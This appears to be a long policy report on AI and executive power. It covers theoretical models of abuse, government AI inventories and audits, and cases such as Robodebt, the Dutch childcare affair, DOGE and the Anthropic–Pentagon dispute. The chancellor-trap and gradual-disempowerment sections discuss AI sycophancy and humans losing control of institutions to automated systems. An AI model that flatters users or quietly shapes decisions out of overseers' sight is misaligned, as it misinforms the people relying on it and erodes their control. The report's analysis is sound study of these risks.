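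Peterson does not estimate these quantities for any real government, so the numbers in this example are invented. Let μ₀ be 0.05, η be 0.5 and *s* be 0.8, and suppose the public will accept a 20% chance of successful abuse under an autocrat. The right-hand side is then 0.223, so the highest acceptable value of *x* is (0.223 − 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.43, which means the government can put up to 43% of its decisions through the system. At 60%, an autocrat's chance of success rises to 25%. If one successor in ten is autocratic, the overall chance of successful abuse is 2.5%. Safeguards that halved η would raise the limit to 87%.

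If codification stays fixed, the chance of abuse rises smoothly, from 16% when the system handles 30% of decisions to 25% when it handles 60%. This threshold is only the point where the risk passes a figure that somebody chose. Peterson also writes that the danger rises sharply as AI procedures spread, which is more plausible if codification increases along with scale, as he expects.

### When more codification raises the risk

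In Peterson's model, codification makes blatant abuse easier to catch, because departures from uniform rules stand out, but it also makes the review easier to learn and exploit. Peterson assumes that early rules provide most of the protection against blatant abuse, so further codification can eventually do more harm than good.

The table continues the invented example, with 60% of decisions going through the system. The assumed chance that blatant abuse succeeds is 40% without codification and falls quickly as codification increases.

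| Codification (*s*) | Blatant abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 18% | 25% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 31% |

In Peterson's model, total risk is lowest at about half codification. Full codification is riskier than that but still safer than none, so the result does not support abandoning written rules. Reforms often combine better records for overseers with more predictable approval criteria, but in the model the records can only reduce the risk, while the predictability can only increase it.

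He considers the objection that codification may clarify the law and leave fewer grey areas to exploit. If the grey areas shrink fast enough, the harmful effect weakens or disappears. The model cannot show how fast they shrink in practice, and the rate may differ between, for example, tax assessment, where rules can be precise, and emergency powers.

Peterson also treats the weaknesses in different parts of the government as separate, although agencies may share software and testing methods. He thinks sharing makes large-scale use more dangerous, since a trick that works in one agency may work in others. This is only partly right, because sharing can also make a failure less likely. If ten agencies each had an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 40%. If all ten used the same system, the chance would be 5%, but a flaw would affect all of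 them at once.

### Why governments may not undo it

In this model, a temporary crisis can create a lasting risk. Suppose a recession sharply increases benefit claims, and a government expands AI-assisted review to cope. Safeguards take longer to put in place than software because they may need new laws, independent staff and separate budgets. The government can therefore cross the threshold without weakening any safeguard.

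After the recession, a new democratic government might want to make the system harder to exploit. By then the department has built its daily work around the system, and Peterson assumes that larger systems cost more to take apart. Each further repair also brings less benefit, because the remaining risk is smaller. A sensible government stops when the next repair would cost more than it is worth, which may be before the risk returns to an acceptable level. A government with lower repair costs or a stronger fear of autocracy would go further.

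### The chancellor trap

Niu argues that a leader can have the final say on everything and still lose control, because somebody else decides what reaches the leader's desk. Niu distinguishes the formal right to decide from the practical capacity to govern, using examples mainly from imperial China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister to take all executive power for himself. But no emperor could deal with all the documents arriving from the provinces, so a Grand Secretariat emerged whose staff attached a proposed reply to each one. Approving a draft took the emperor only a stroke of red ink, while rejecting it meant he had to work out another reply, so over time the drafts effectively became the decisions.

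This precedent fits poorly with Forethought's theory, because an attempt to remove intermediaries created new ones. Niu sees the same problem when a busy official signs a fluent draft written by a language model.

Intermediaries can also gain power by controlling the order in which information arrives. After a rebellion in the Tang dynasty, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine could not affect a military campaign if it arrived after the emperor had approved it. Niu compares the eunuchs to the search software that selects documents for an AI system to summarise. The user cannot easily find out which documents the software left out.

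Niu's third precedent is less convincing. In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse and punished officials who disagreed. Niu likens this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human approval to agree with their users. Both can leave a ruler misinformed, but Zhao Gao was deliberately frightening his rivals, while sycophancy can occur without any plan.

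The trap depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a minister receives 40 AI-written briefings a week and needs two hours to check each one against the original files. Checking them all would take 80 hours, but she could check two a week at random. If a tenth were misleading and every check exposed the fault, she would have an 88% chance of catching at least one within ten weeks. Leaders are therefore less helpless than Niu suggests, at least against a persistent bias. Random checks work less well against omissions, because a document that the software never found will not be in the file.

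It is also unclear who gains power. China's secretaries and eunuchs had interests of their own, but Niu describes the modern chancellor as often a layer of software, which may have no aims. Power might pass to the company that trained the model, to the officials who configure the search, or to nobody in particular if drafts lean in a direction that no one chose.

Niu tests a related idea with data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a government put more of its services online, an AI failure was less likely to appear the following year in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and other public sources. The evidence is weak because the main estimate uses 80 observations and is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and a second method that gave a clearer result used just six countries. Niu concedes that the data cannot show whether these governments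 had fewer AI failures or only fewer reported ones, but cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as a case where harm built up with little public notice. The data also do not measure who controlled any decision, so they do not test the main theory.

### Gradual disempowerment

The chancellor trap resembles a wider thesis called gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose control of their institutions step by step without anybody seizing power. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies this thesis to governments that rely on AI far more capable than today's. Human deliberation would look slow and expensive compared with the software, so institutions would keep cutting it back. Officials would lose the skills they needed to question the software, which would make further delegation seem sensible. Citizens would still vote and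 legislatures would still pass budgets, but automated systems would make the important decisions.

Both theories separate formal authority from real control, but they differ on who loses control and whether it can be regained. In the chancellor trap, a leader loses control to an intermediary inside the state, and Niu thinks better records and compulsory checks could restore it. In gradual disempowerment, everyone loses control, including the officials who run the systems, and the same process in the economy and culture makes the loss harder to correct through politics. Sahoo argues that the loss eventually becomes irreversible.

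Sahoo supports this with a simulation in which human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These timelines follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not forecasts. The most doubtful assumption is that institutions will not notice the decline and pay to stop it. Governments sometimes pay for capacity that looks wasteful in normal times, such as military reserves, and they would have a reason to do the same for human expertise if they could see it disappearing.

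### How to tell the theories apart

Each theory rests on an untested assumption. Forethought assumes that a leader could replace enough people with obedient AI before those people, or rivals with their own AI, stopped the leader. Peterson assumes that a new government can learn the limits of an automated review faster than courts and other overseers can respond. Niu assumes that leaders will usually accept AI-written summaries and drafts because checking them takes too much effort.

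The theories make different predictions about what happens when either the leader or the AI system changes and the other stays the same.

| Theory | New leader, same AI system | Same leader, new AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, with AI openly loyal to the leader | Decisions quickly follow the new leader's wishes, with few refusals or leaks | Little changes if the new system is equally obedient |
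| Peterson | Contested decisions that pass review become more common, especially where AI review is widespread and standardised | Such decisions become less common until the leader learns the new limits |
| Niu | Decisions change less than the new leader intended | Decisions change although the leader's aims have not |

A change of leader is hard to use as a test, because new governments change policy for ordinary reasons and may replace the software at the same time. The review system's records would be more useful for testing Peterson's theory than the decisions themselves. If the theory is right, the records should show officials resubmitting the same flagged proposal with small changes until it passes. A supplier's routine update in the middle of a leader's term would be a good test of Niu's theory. If similar cases then got different answers without new instructions from the leader,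 the software would be influencing the decisions.

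## Inventories, audits and statistical studies of AI in government

Theories about AI and executive power depend partly on how much AI governments use, and what for. Federal law requires most US agencies to list their AI uses every year, and the United Kingdom and the Netherlands keep registers under different rules. Governments report on themselves in all these lists, so outside auditors' findings matter. China publishes no comparable list, but economists have used its purchasing records to study AI and political control.

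### What the US inventory contains

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, combines the agencies' lists into one file. The 2025 edition, published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Each entry is a "use case", a purpose for which an agency uses AI, plans to use it or recently stopped using it. A model that one laboratory is testing and a voice assistant that answers calls from veterans therefore each count as one entry.

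According to the Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), 1,818 of these uses were deployed or in pilot as of 13 April. That figure is probably too high. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of the official file, counts 1,040 deployed uses and 440 pilots, 1,480 in total. Another 1,479 had not reached the pilot stage, and agencies had retired 314. The remaining 338 entries have no recognised stage, and the total reaches 1,818 only if all of them count as deployed or in pilot.

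Estimates of growth also differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% since 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%. The higher figure starts from a 2024 count of 1,757 uses. The lower figure is the better estimate because it is consistent with the final 2024 count of 2,133 in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

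Some of that growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425. Its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that NASA had begun to include research projects it previously omitted, and that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51%.

The table shows the five agencies with the most entries and two others that make many decisions about individuals. "High-impact" is the official label for uses that can seriously affect people's rights or safety.

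| Agency | All uses | High-impact uses | High-impact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Whole inventory | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Science is the most common purpose, with 758 uses, largely because of NASA. Administration has 424, information technology 394, law enforcement 285, and health and medicine 272. Benefits processing has only 56. These figures are incomplete because agencies left the purpose blank for many entries. Brookings found that law enforcement accounted for 54% of the Justice Department's uses and 36% of Homeland Security's, while about half of the Social Security Administration's uses supported services and benefits.

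The total includes more than advanced AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) points out that the official definition also covers simple statistical models, such as one that Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' health risks. A July 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, better shows how fast newer systems were spreading. At 11 agencies, uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, when they made up about a quarter of all the AI uses those agencies reported.

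### The rules in memo M-25-21

OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the reporting rules and the safeguards for high-impact uses. AI is high-impact under the memo when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This can be true even if a person makes the final decision. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, deciding claims for benefits, assessing asylum seekers and screening applicants for federal jobs.

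Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it and maintain suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision must have access to human review and an appeal, "when appropriate". The agency must also invite feedback from users and the public where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

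There are several ways around these requirements:

- An official can decide that a use on the presumed list does not meet the definition after all, and record the reasons.
- The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it where the law allows.
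- Pilots are exempt if they are small and temporary and the chief AI officer approves them.
- The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards to any of their AI.

The chief AI officer's job includes promoting AI as well as controlling it, so the person who decides on a waiver also has a reason to grant one. No outside body has to approve the decision.

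The president's budget office wrote these rules, and a later president can change them, as happened when M-25-21 replaced a memo that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. Friedler and Selbst argue that the new version kept most of the old one's structure, including the duty to stop using systems that do not comply. But it dropped election security and many uses in education from the list of presumed cases. Friedler is not neutral about the earlier memo, because she worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, but this makes her finding of continuity more credible. The duty to publish an inventory is harder for a president to remove because Congress put it in a statute.

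### Deciding what counts as high-impact

The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies a lot of room for interpretation. Suppose software ranks 500 tips about possible threats, and an investigator has time to read only the first 50. The investigator decides what to do about those 50, so an agency could say that the software was not the principal basis for any decision, even though its ranking determined which 450 tips nobody read. Niu's account of the palace eunuchs, who chose which reports the emperor saw first, describes the same kind of influence.

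This has affected how agencies classify their AI uses. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept the stricter label on 175 of the uses they had flagged in 2024, removed it from 32 and added it to eight others. The 32 include a system for sorting threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the removals by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

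Agencies also apply the phrase differently. Brookings reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated a use as high-impact only if the AI's output was the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, part of the same department, labelled uses high-impact even while noting that officers did not rely on the AI alone.

Across the government, agencies ruled that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. With those uses included, the high-impact share would be about 15% instead of 12%, close to the 16.5% that agencies flagged under the Biden rules. The apparent fall in risky uses may therefore come mostly from the new classification. Friedler suggested a simpler test to FedScoop: whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover the threat-sorting software, but also many minor tools.

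Hiring may be the next area where the high-impact category shrinks. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that AI used to screen applicants is high-impact when it is a principal basis for the decision, so the advice depends on treating the AI as only a support.

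### Whether the safeguards exist

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics reports that agencies left each safeguard question blank for about 71% of high-impact uses, but this figure overstates the problem because it includes systems not yet in use, for which agencies do not have to answer. A blank also does not prove the safeguard is missing.

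Agencies answered the question about appeals for 128 high-impact uses. An appeal process existed for 16 of these and was still in progress for 78. For the other 34, the agency answered that the question did not apply.

Some agencies filled in the gaps around the April deadline. Veterans Affairs added answers for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or ended any use that fell short. These changes suggest that a deadline backed by a threat to switch systems off can improve compliance, at least as agencies report it. But NASA claimed that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, while its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and nobody had completed an independent review.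 A few agencies appear to have missed the deadline, and OMB's rules rely on agencies to shut down their own systems.

In an early audit of 23 civilian agencies' AI inventories, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that 15 agencies add missing information and bring their data into line with the official guidance. In March 2026, GAO reported that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of the ten privacy problems that a panel of experts had identified for organisations using AI (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). For example, agencies had no clear instructions on how to audit systems that process sensitive information. GAO's audits examined records and guidance, so they do not show how often an AI system wrongly refused somebody a benefit.

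### Checking work against the president's orders

Some entries are directly relevant to Rozenshtein's prediction that presidents will use AI to apply their preferences throughout the government. Several agencies in the health department reported using AI to check compliance with executive orders or other administration policies. For example, according to FedScoop, the Administration for Children and Families, which funds services for families, uses two tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

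Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested that AI could examine executive orders and other policy documents to keep agencies' work consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent".

Existing tools do less than the model Rozenshtein imagines, because they only compare documents with orders the president has signed. But they can read every grant and job description in an agency, which a few officials could not do. The inventory cannot show how many grants the agency cancelled because of these tools, or whether staff ever overruled them.

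### Uses that the inventory misses

Agencies do not have to describe most everyday uses of commercial AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common tasks that they can report in bulk, such as drafting documents, summarising long reports, writing code and sorting incoming email. The US International Trade Commission, which investigates trade disputes, listed no individual uses in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026). It confirmed only that it used Microsoft's Copilot for several of these tasks, with between 1 and 100 users for each.

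This matters because such tools are now widespread. Ueland said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. It also matters because the chancellor trap starts with ordinary summaries and drafts. If a minister's staff began to rely on AI for every briefing, the change might appear in an inventory like this only as a "yes" beside "summarizing".

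The Defense Department and intelligence agencies do not submit inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems. According to Brookings, the data also omit the Department of Government Efficiency, which the administration set up to find waste and cut staff. Agencies may withhold an entry from the public if disclosure would break the law or government policy, but OMB forbids them to do so just to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counts 24 withheld entries, but the number of secret uses elsewhere is unknown.

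The definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a program that refuses benefits under a fixed formula can harm thousands of people without appearing in the inventory.

Finally, an agency can only report the AI use it knows about. If an official pastes a case file into a chatbot on a private phone, the inventory will not show it, and even approved use may leave little trace. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the National Archives advised that AI used for "personal convenience" is exempt from the rules on keeping records. If officials apply that phrase broadly, investigators may be unable to find out whether AI influenced a decision.

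### The British and Dutch registers

The UK requires entries for fewer tools but asks for more explanation of each. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard became compulsory for central government departments in 2024, and the government then extended it to some of the public bodies under them. These departments and bodies must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Tools that only help officials with internal work are usually exempt, and departments can leave out information that freedom of information law would let them withhold.

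Public bodies were slow to publish the required records of their AI tools. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, while 70% were piloting it or planning to. Yet the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. Some of the unrecorded tools may not have met the threshold for a record, but the committee treated the low number as a failure of transparency.

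The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022. Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies can list their algorithms in it, including simple rule-based programs that the US inventory would exclude. By late 2025 it had more than 1,000 entries. No general law required public bodies to register their algorithms, but the central government had promised to register its most important ones.

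The Netherlands Court of Audit tested how complete the register was by asking government organisations directly. In October 2024 it reported that 70 organisations had disclosed 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. The audit is more useful than another count of entries because it compares what organisations publish with what they tell an auditor. Its total may still be too low, since it depended on the organisations' own answers.

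The totals therefore cannot be used to rank countries. The US figure is about a hundred times the UK figure from 2025, but the US counts plans, pilots and research as well as systems in use, while the UK counts only tools with a significant public effect.

### Protests and facial recognition in China

Registers contain little information about whether governments use AI to keep themselves in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman used China's purchasing records to study this question. They looked at facial recognition, an older and much narrower technology than advanced AI.

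The four economists collected almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified purchases of facial recognition systems. They compared these with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports. In the quarter after unrest in an area, its local government bought significantly more facial recognition systems for the police, along with more high-resolution cameras.

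It is harder to show that the technology reduced later protests, because places that buy it differ from places that do not. The researchers therefore used changes in the weather, which affect how likely people are to protest and which local governments cannot control. Weather that favoured protest led to less additional unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they could not estimate the technology's effect directly. The same local governments may also have hired more police or tightened censorship, which could explain part of the difference. Censorship might also have kept some protests out of the news reports.

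The purchases also helped the suppliers. In the two years after winning a facial recognition contract, companies produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for private customers. The researchers conclude that political control and innovation can reinforce each other, because a government that buys AI to suppress protest also pays for the development of better AI.

In later work on international trade, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than established democracies to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. This suggests that the demand extends beyond Chinese local governments, but it does not show that an elected government would respond to protests in the same way or that the imported systems suppress them.

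## Four documented cases from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States

Inquiries and lawsuits can show how a bad decision got through and who tried to stop it, because they compel officials to hand over documents and answer questions. An inventory can record that a department uses a piece of software, but it rarely shows these things. All four cases below left a record of this kind, though the one for the US Department of Government Efficiency is thin. In each case, it matters who ordered the project, what the software did, who objected, how the public found out, how long it took to stop and whether anybody answered for it.

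The Australian and Dutch cases involved older automated systems, one of which did little more than arithmetic, so they are historical background rather than evidence about advanced AI. The two American cases involve language models.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits fortnightly and reduces each payment based on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds annual totals, and when the two sets of figures disagreed, compliance staff used to investigate, often by asking employers for payslips. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 according to Mortgage Business, dropped most of that work. Its software divided a person's annual income by the number of fortnights and used the average as their earnings for each one. The scheme treated anyone who could not prove otherwise as owing a debt.

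Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a full benefit is $500 a fortnight, the first $100 of earnings does not count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims the benefit for the second half, when she earns nothing.

| | Her actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight at work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
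| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefit | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported everything correctly, but the software still produces a debt of $5,850. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and people who claim benefits for part of a year usually don't have one. She would need payslips to disprove the debt, possibly from an employer she had left years before.

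*Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

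Officials in the Department of Human Services, which made the payments, proposed the scheme to save money, and the Cabinet approved it in 2015. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, which required a calculation for each fortnight. The proposal to the Cabinet nevertheless said that the law did not need to change. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding. In 2018 Social Services received draft advice from an outside law firm that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and it never asked the firm to finalise the advice.

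Robodebt counts against the theory that career officials restrain ministers. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes described how far public servants would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Some staff objected, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer. She wrote to the head of the department in 2017 to explain how the scheme was producing false debts, but her warning changed nothing.

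Outside checks also failed for several years. Many recipients appealed, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department accepted each loss rather than appeal, which would have led to a more public hearing. It kept using averaging for other recipients. The commission also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, as barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes. These watchdogs might have linked the individual complaints.

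The public learned of the problem from recipients and journalists. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, heavy criticism had begun by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted for almost three more years. A court case led it to stop relying on averaging alone. In November 2019, five years after its own lawyers' warning, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful.

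The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 class action settlement at $1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Compensation came to $112 million, less than $300 a person on average. In September 2025, after the royal commission had uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to court approval.

Individuals have faced fewer consequences. The Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) summarises a recommendation by Holmes that directly addresses the 2015 decision: a new policy proposal should specify whether it needs a change in the law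 and include the legal advice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims later. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials received high-scoring files with no explanation of the score. Without knowing why an application had been flagged, an official was poorly placed to check it independently.

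The model only selected people for investigation. Most of the financial harm came from how officials then applied the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not document their full share, the authority often demanded the entire year's allowance back. In a hypothetical case, a mother receives €9,000 towards a €10,000 bill and can prove that she paid only €900 of the remaining €1,000. She would have to repay the full €9,000 because she could not document €100. If officials also decided she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she could not get a normal repayment plan. Families lost homes and jobs over such debts.

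No single person ordered this. In 2013 the press reported that Bulgarian gangs were claiming Dutch benefits, and politicians from many parties demanded a tougher approach to fraud. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), a parliamentary committee chaired by Chris van Dam blamed all three branches of the state. Parliament had passed a law that made almost no allowance for hardship, and ministers and officials had enforced it harshly and kept parliament poorly informed. The administrative courts had upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019.

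That finding limits what the affair can show about software. Choosing parents at random would have spread the investigations more fairly, but the parents selected would still have faced the same demands. The model did make some parents more likely than others to face them. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

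As in Australia, an official had warned of the problem in writing. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it did not reach parliament until years later. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also criticised the treatment of these parents. The affair became a national scandal only after two members of parliament, journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, had forced the release of documents over the next two years.

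Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the committee reported. An election was two months away, and Rutte also led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority.

Redress has been slow. The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses. By early 2025 almost 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognised about 40,000 as victims, but many were still waiting for somebody to assess their full losses. Van Dam, who by then chaired an advisory committee on the recovery operation, proposed faster routes to a settlement. Palmen became the minister responsible for compensation in December 2024. The affair also helped build support for the Dutch algorithm register.

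### The Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, and Elon Musk led its early work. In further orders that February, Trump told agencies to review contracts, grants and regulations with DOGE staff. The orders establish who called for the reviews but don't specify a method. The evidence about AI comes from sworn testimony, published code and press reports, and its strength varies greatly.

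Rozenshtein treats DOGE's use of AI on staff emails as a real example of technology that could monitor loyalty. The first email he discusses, "Fork in the Road", went out in January 2025 and offered employees the chance to resign and stay on the payroll for some months. The text, which the government published, said that employees should be "reliable, loyal, trustworthy" but did not require them to sign a pledge. Rozenshtein says that DOGE used Llama 2, a model from Meta, to review and classify the replies. WIRED reported this in May 2025 after seeing records of the work, but it described a modest purpose, which was to sort the replies so that officials could count who had accepted the offer.

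His second example has weaker support. In February employees received an email asking them to list five things they had done in the past week. Rozenshtein says that DOGE "used AI to assess whether work was mission critical". NBC News had reported, from unnamed sources, that officials planned to feed the answers into a language model for that purpose. That report does not show that they carried out the plan, and Musk publicly described the email as a check that employees were able to reply at all. The government dropped the weekly exercise in August 2025. Rozenshtein is right that software able to sort emails could also assess their tone or signs of dissent, but this is not evidence that anybody used it that way.

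The best evidence comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and museums. In April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,400 grants, and associations of scholars and authors sued. A DOGE staff member testified under oath that he had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked it to say in fewer than 120 characters whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. This is close to the use that Rozenshtein predicted for decisions too minor to reach the president. The method could have captured little of a project that took years to design. The public learned of the method only because the people who lost their grants had the money and organisation to sue.

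The public can read the instructions in a tool that DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code, and Lavingia acknowledged that it contained mistakes. The tool gave a language model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and instructed it to decide whether the work was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. More than 2,000 contracts were marked that way. The tool also got the value of many contracts badly wrong, listing about 1,100 of them at $34 million each when some were worth thousands. Veterans Affairs said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any, and the code does not show how many cancellations depended on the model's answer.

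The evidence on regulations is thinner. In July 2025 the Washington Post described a DOGE presentation that proposed using an AI tool to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

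Nobody shut these projects down the way a court ended Robodebt. Musk left in May 2025, and that November the head of the government's personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, though some of its staff had moved to other agencies. No general inquiry with the powers of a royal commission has examined DOGE's software, and DOGE staff have had to explain their methods mainly in response to lawsuits.

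### The Defense Department and Anthropic

DOGE could run Llama 2 on the government's own computers without asking Meta. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not refuse because it had released the model openly. A company that supplies its model under contract can refuse, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in 2026. Its customer was the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

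Neither side disputed most of the facts up to February 2026 set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

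In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

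On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The government then took several measures:

- On 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
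- Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.
- On 3 March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes.
- On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

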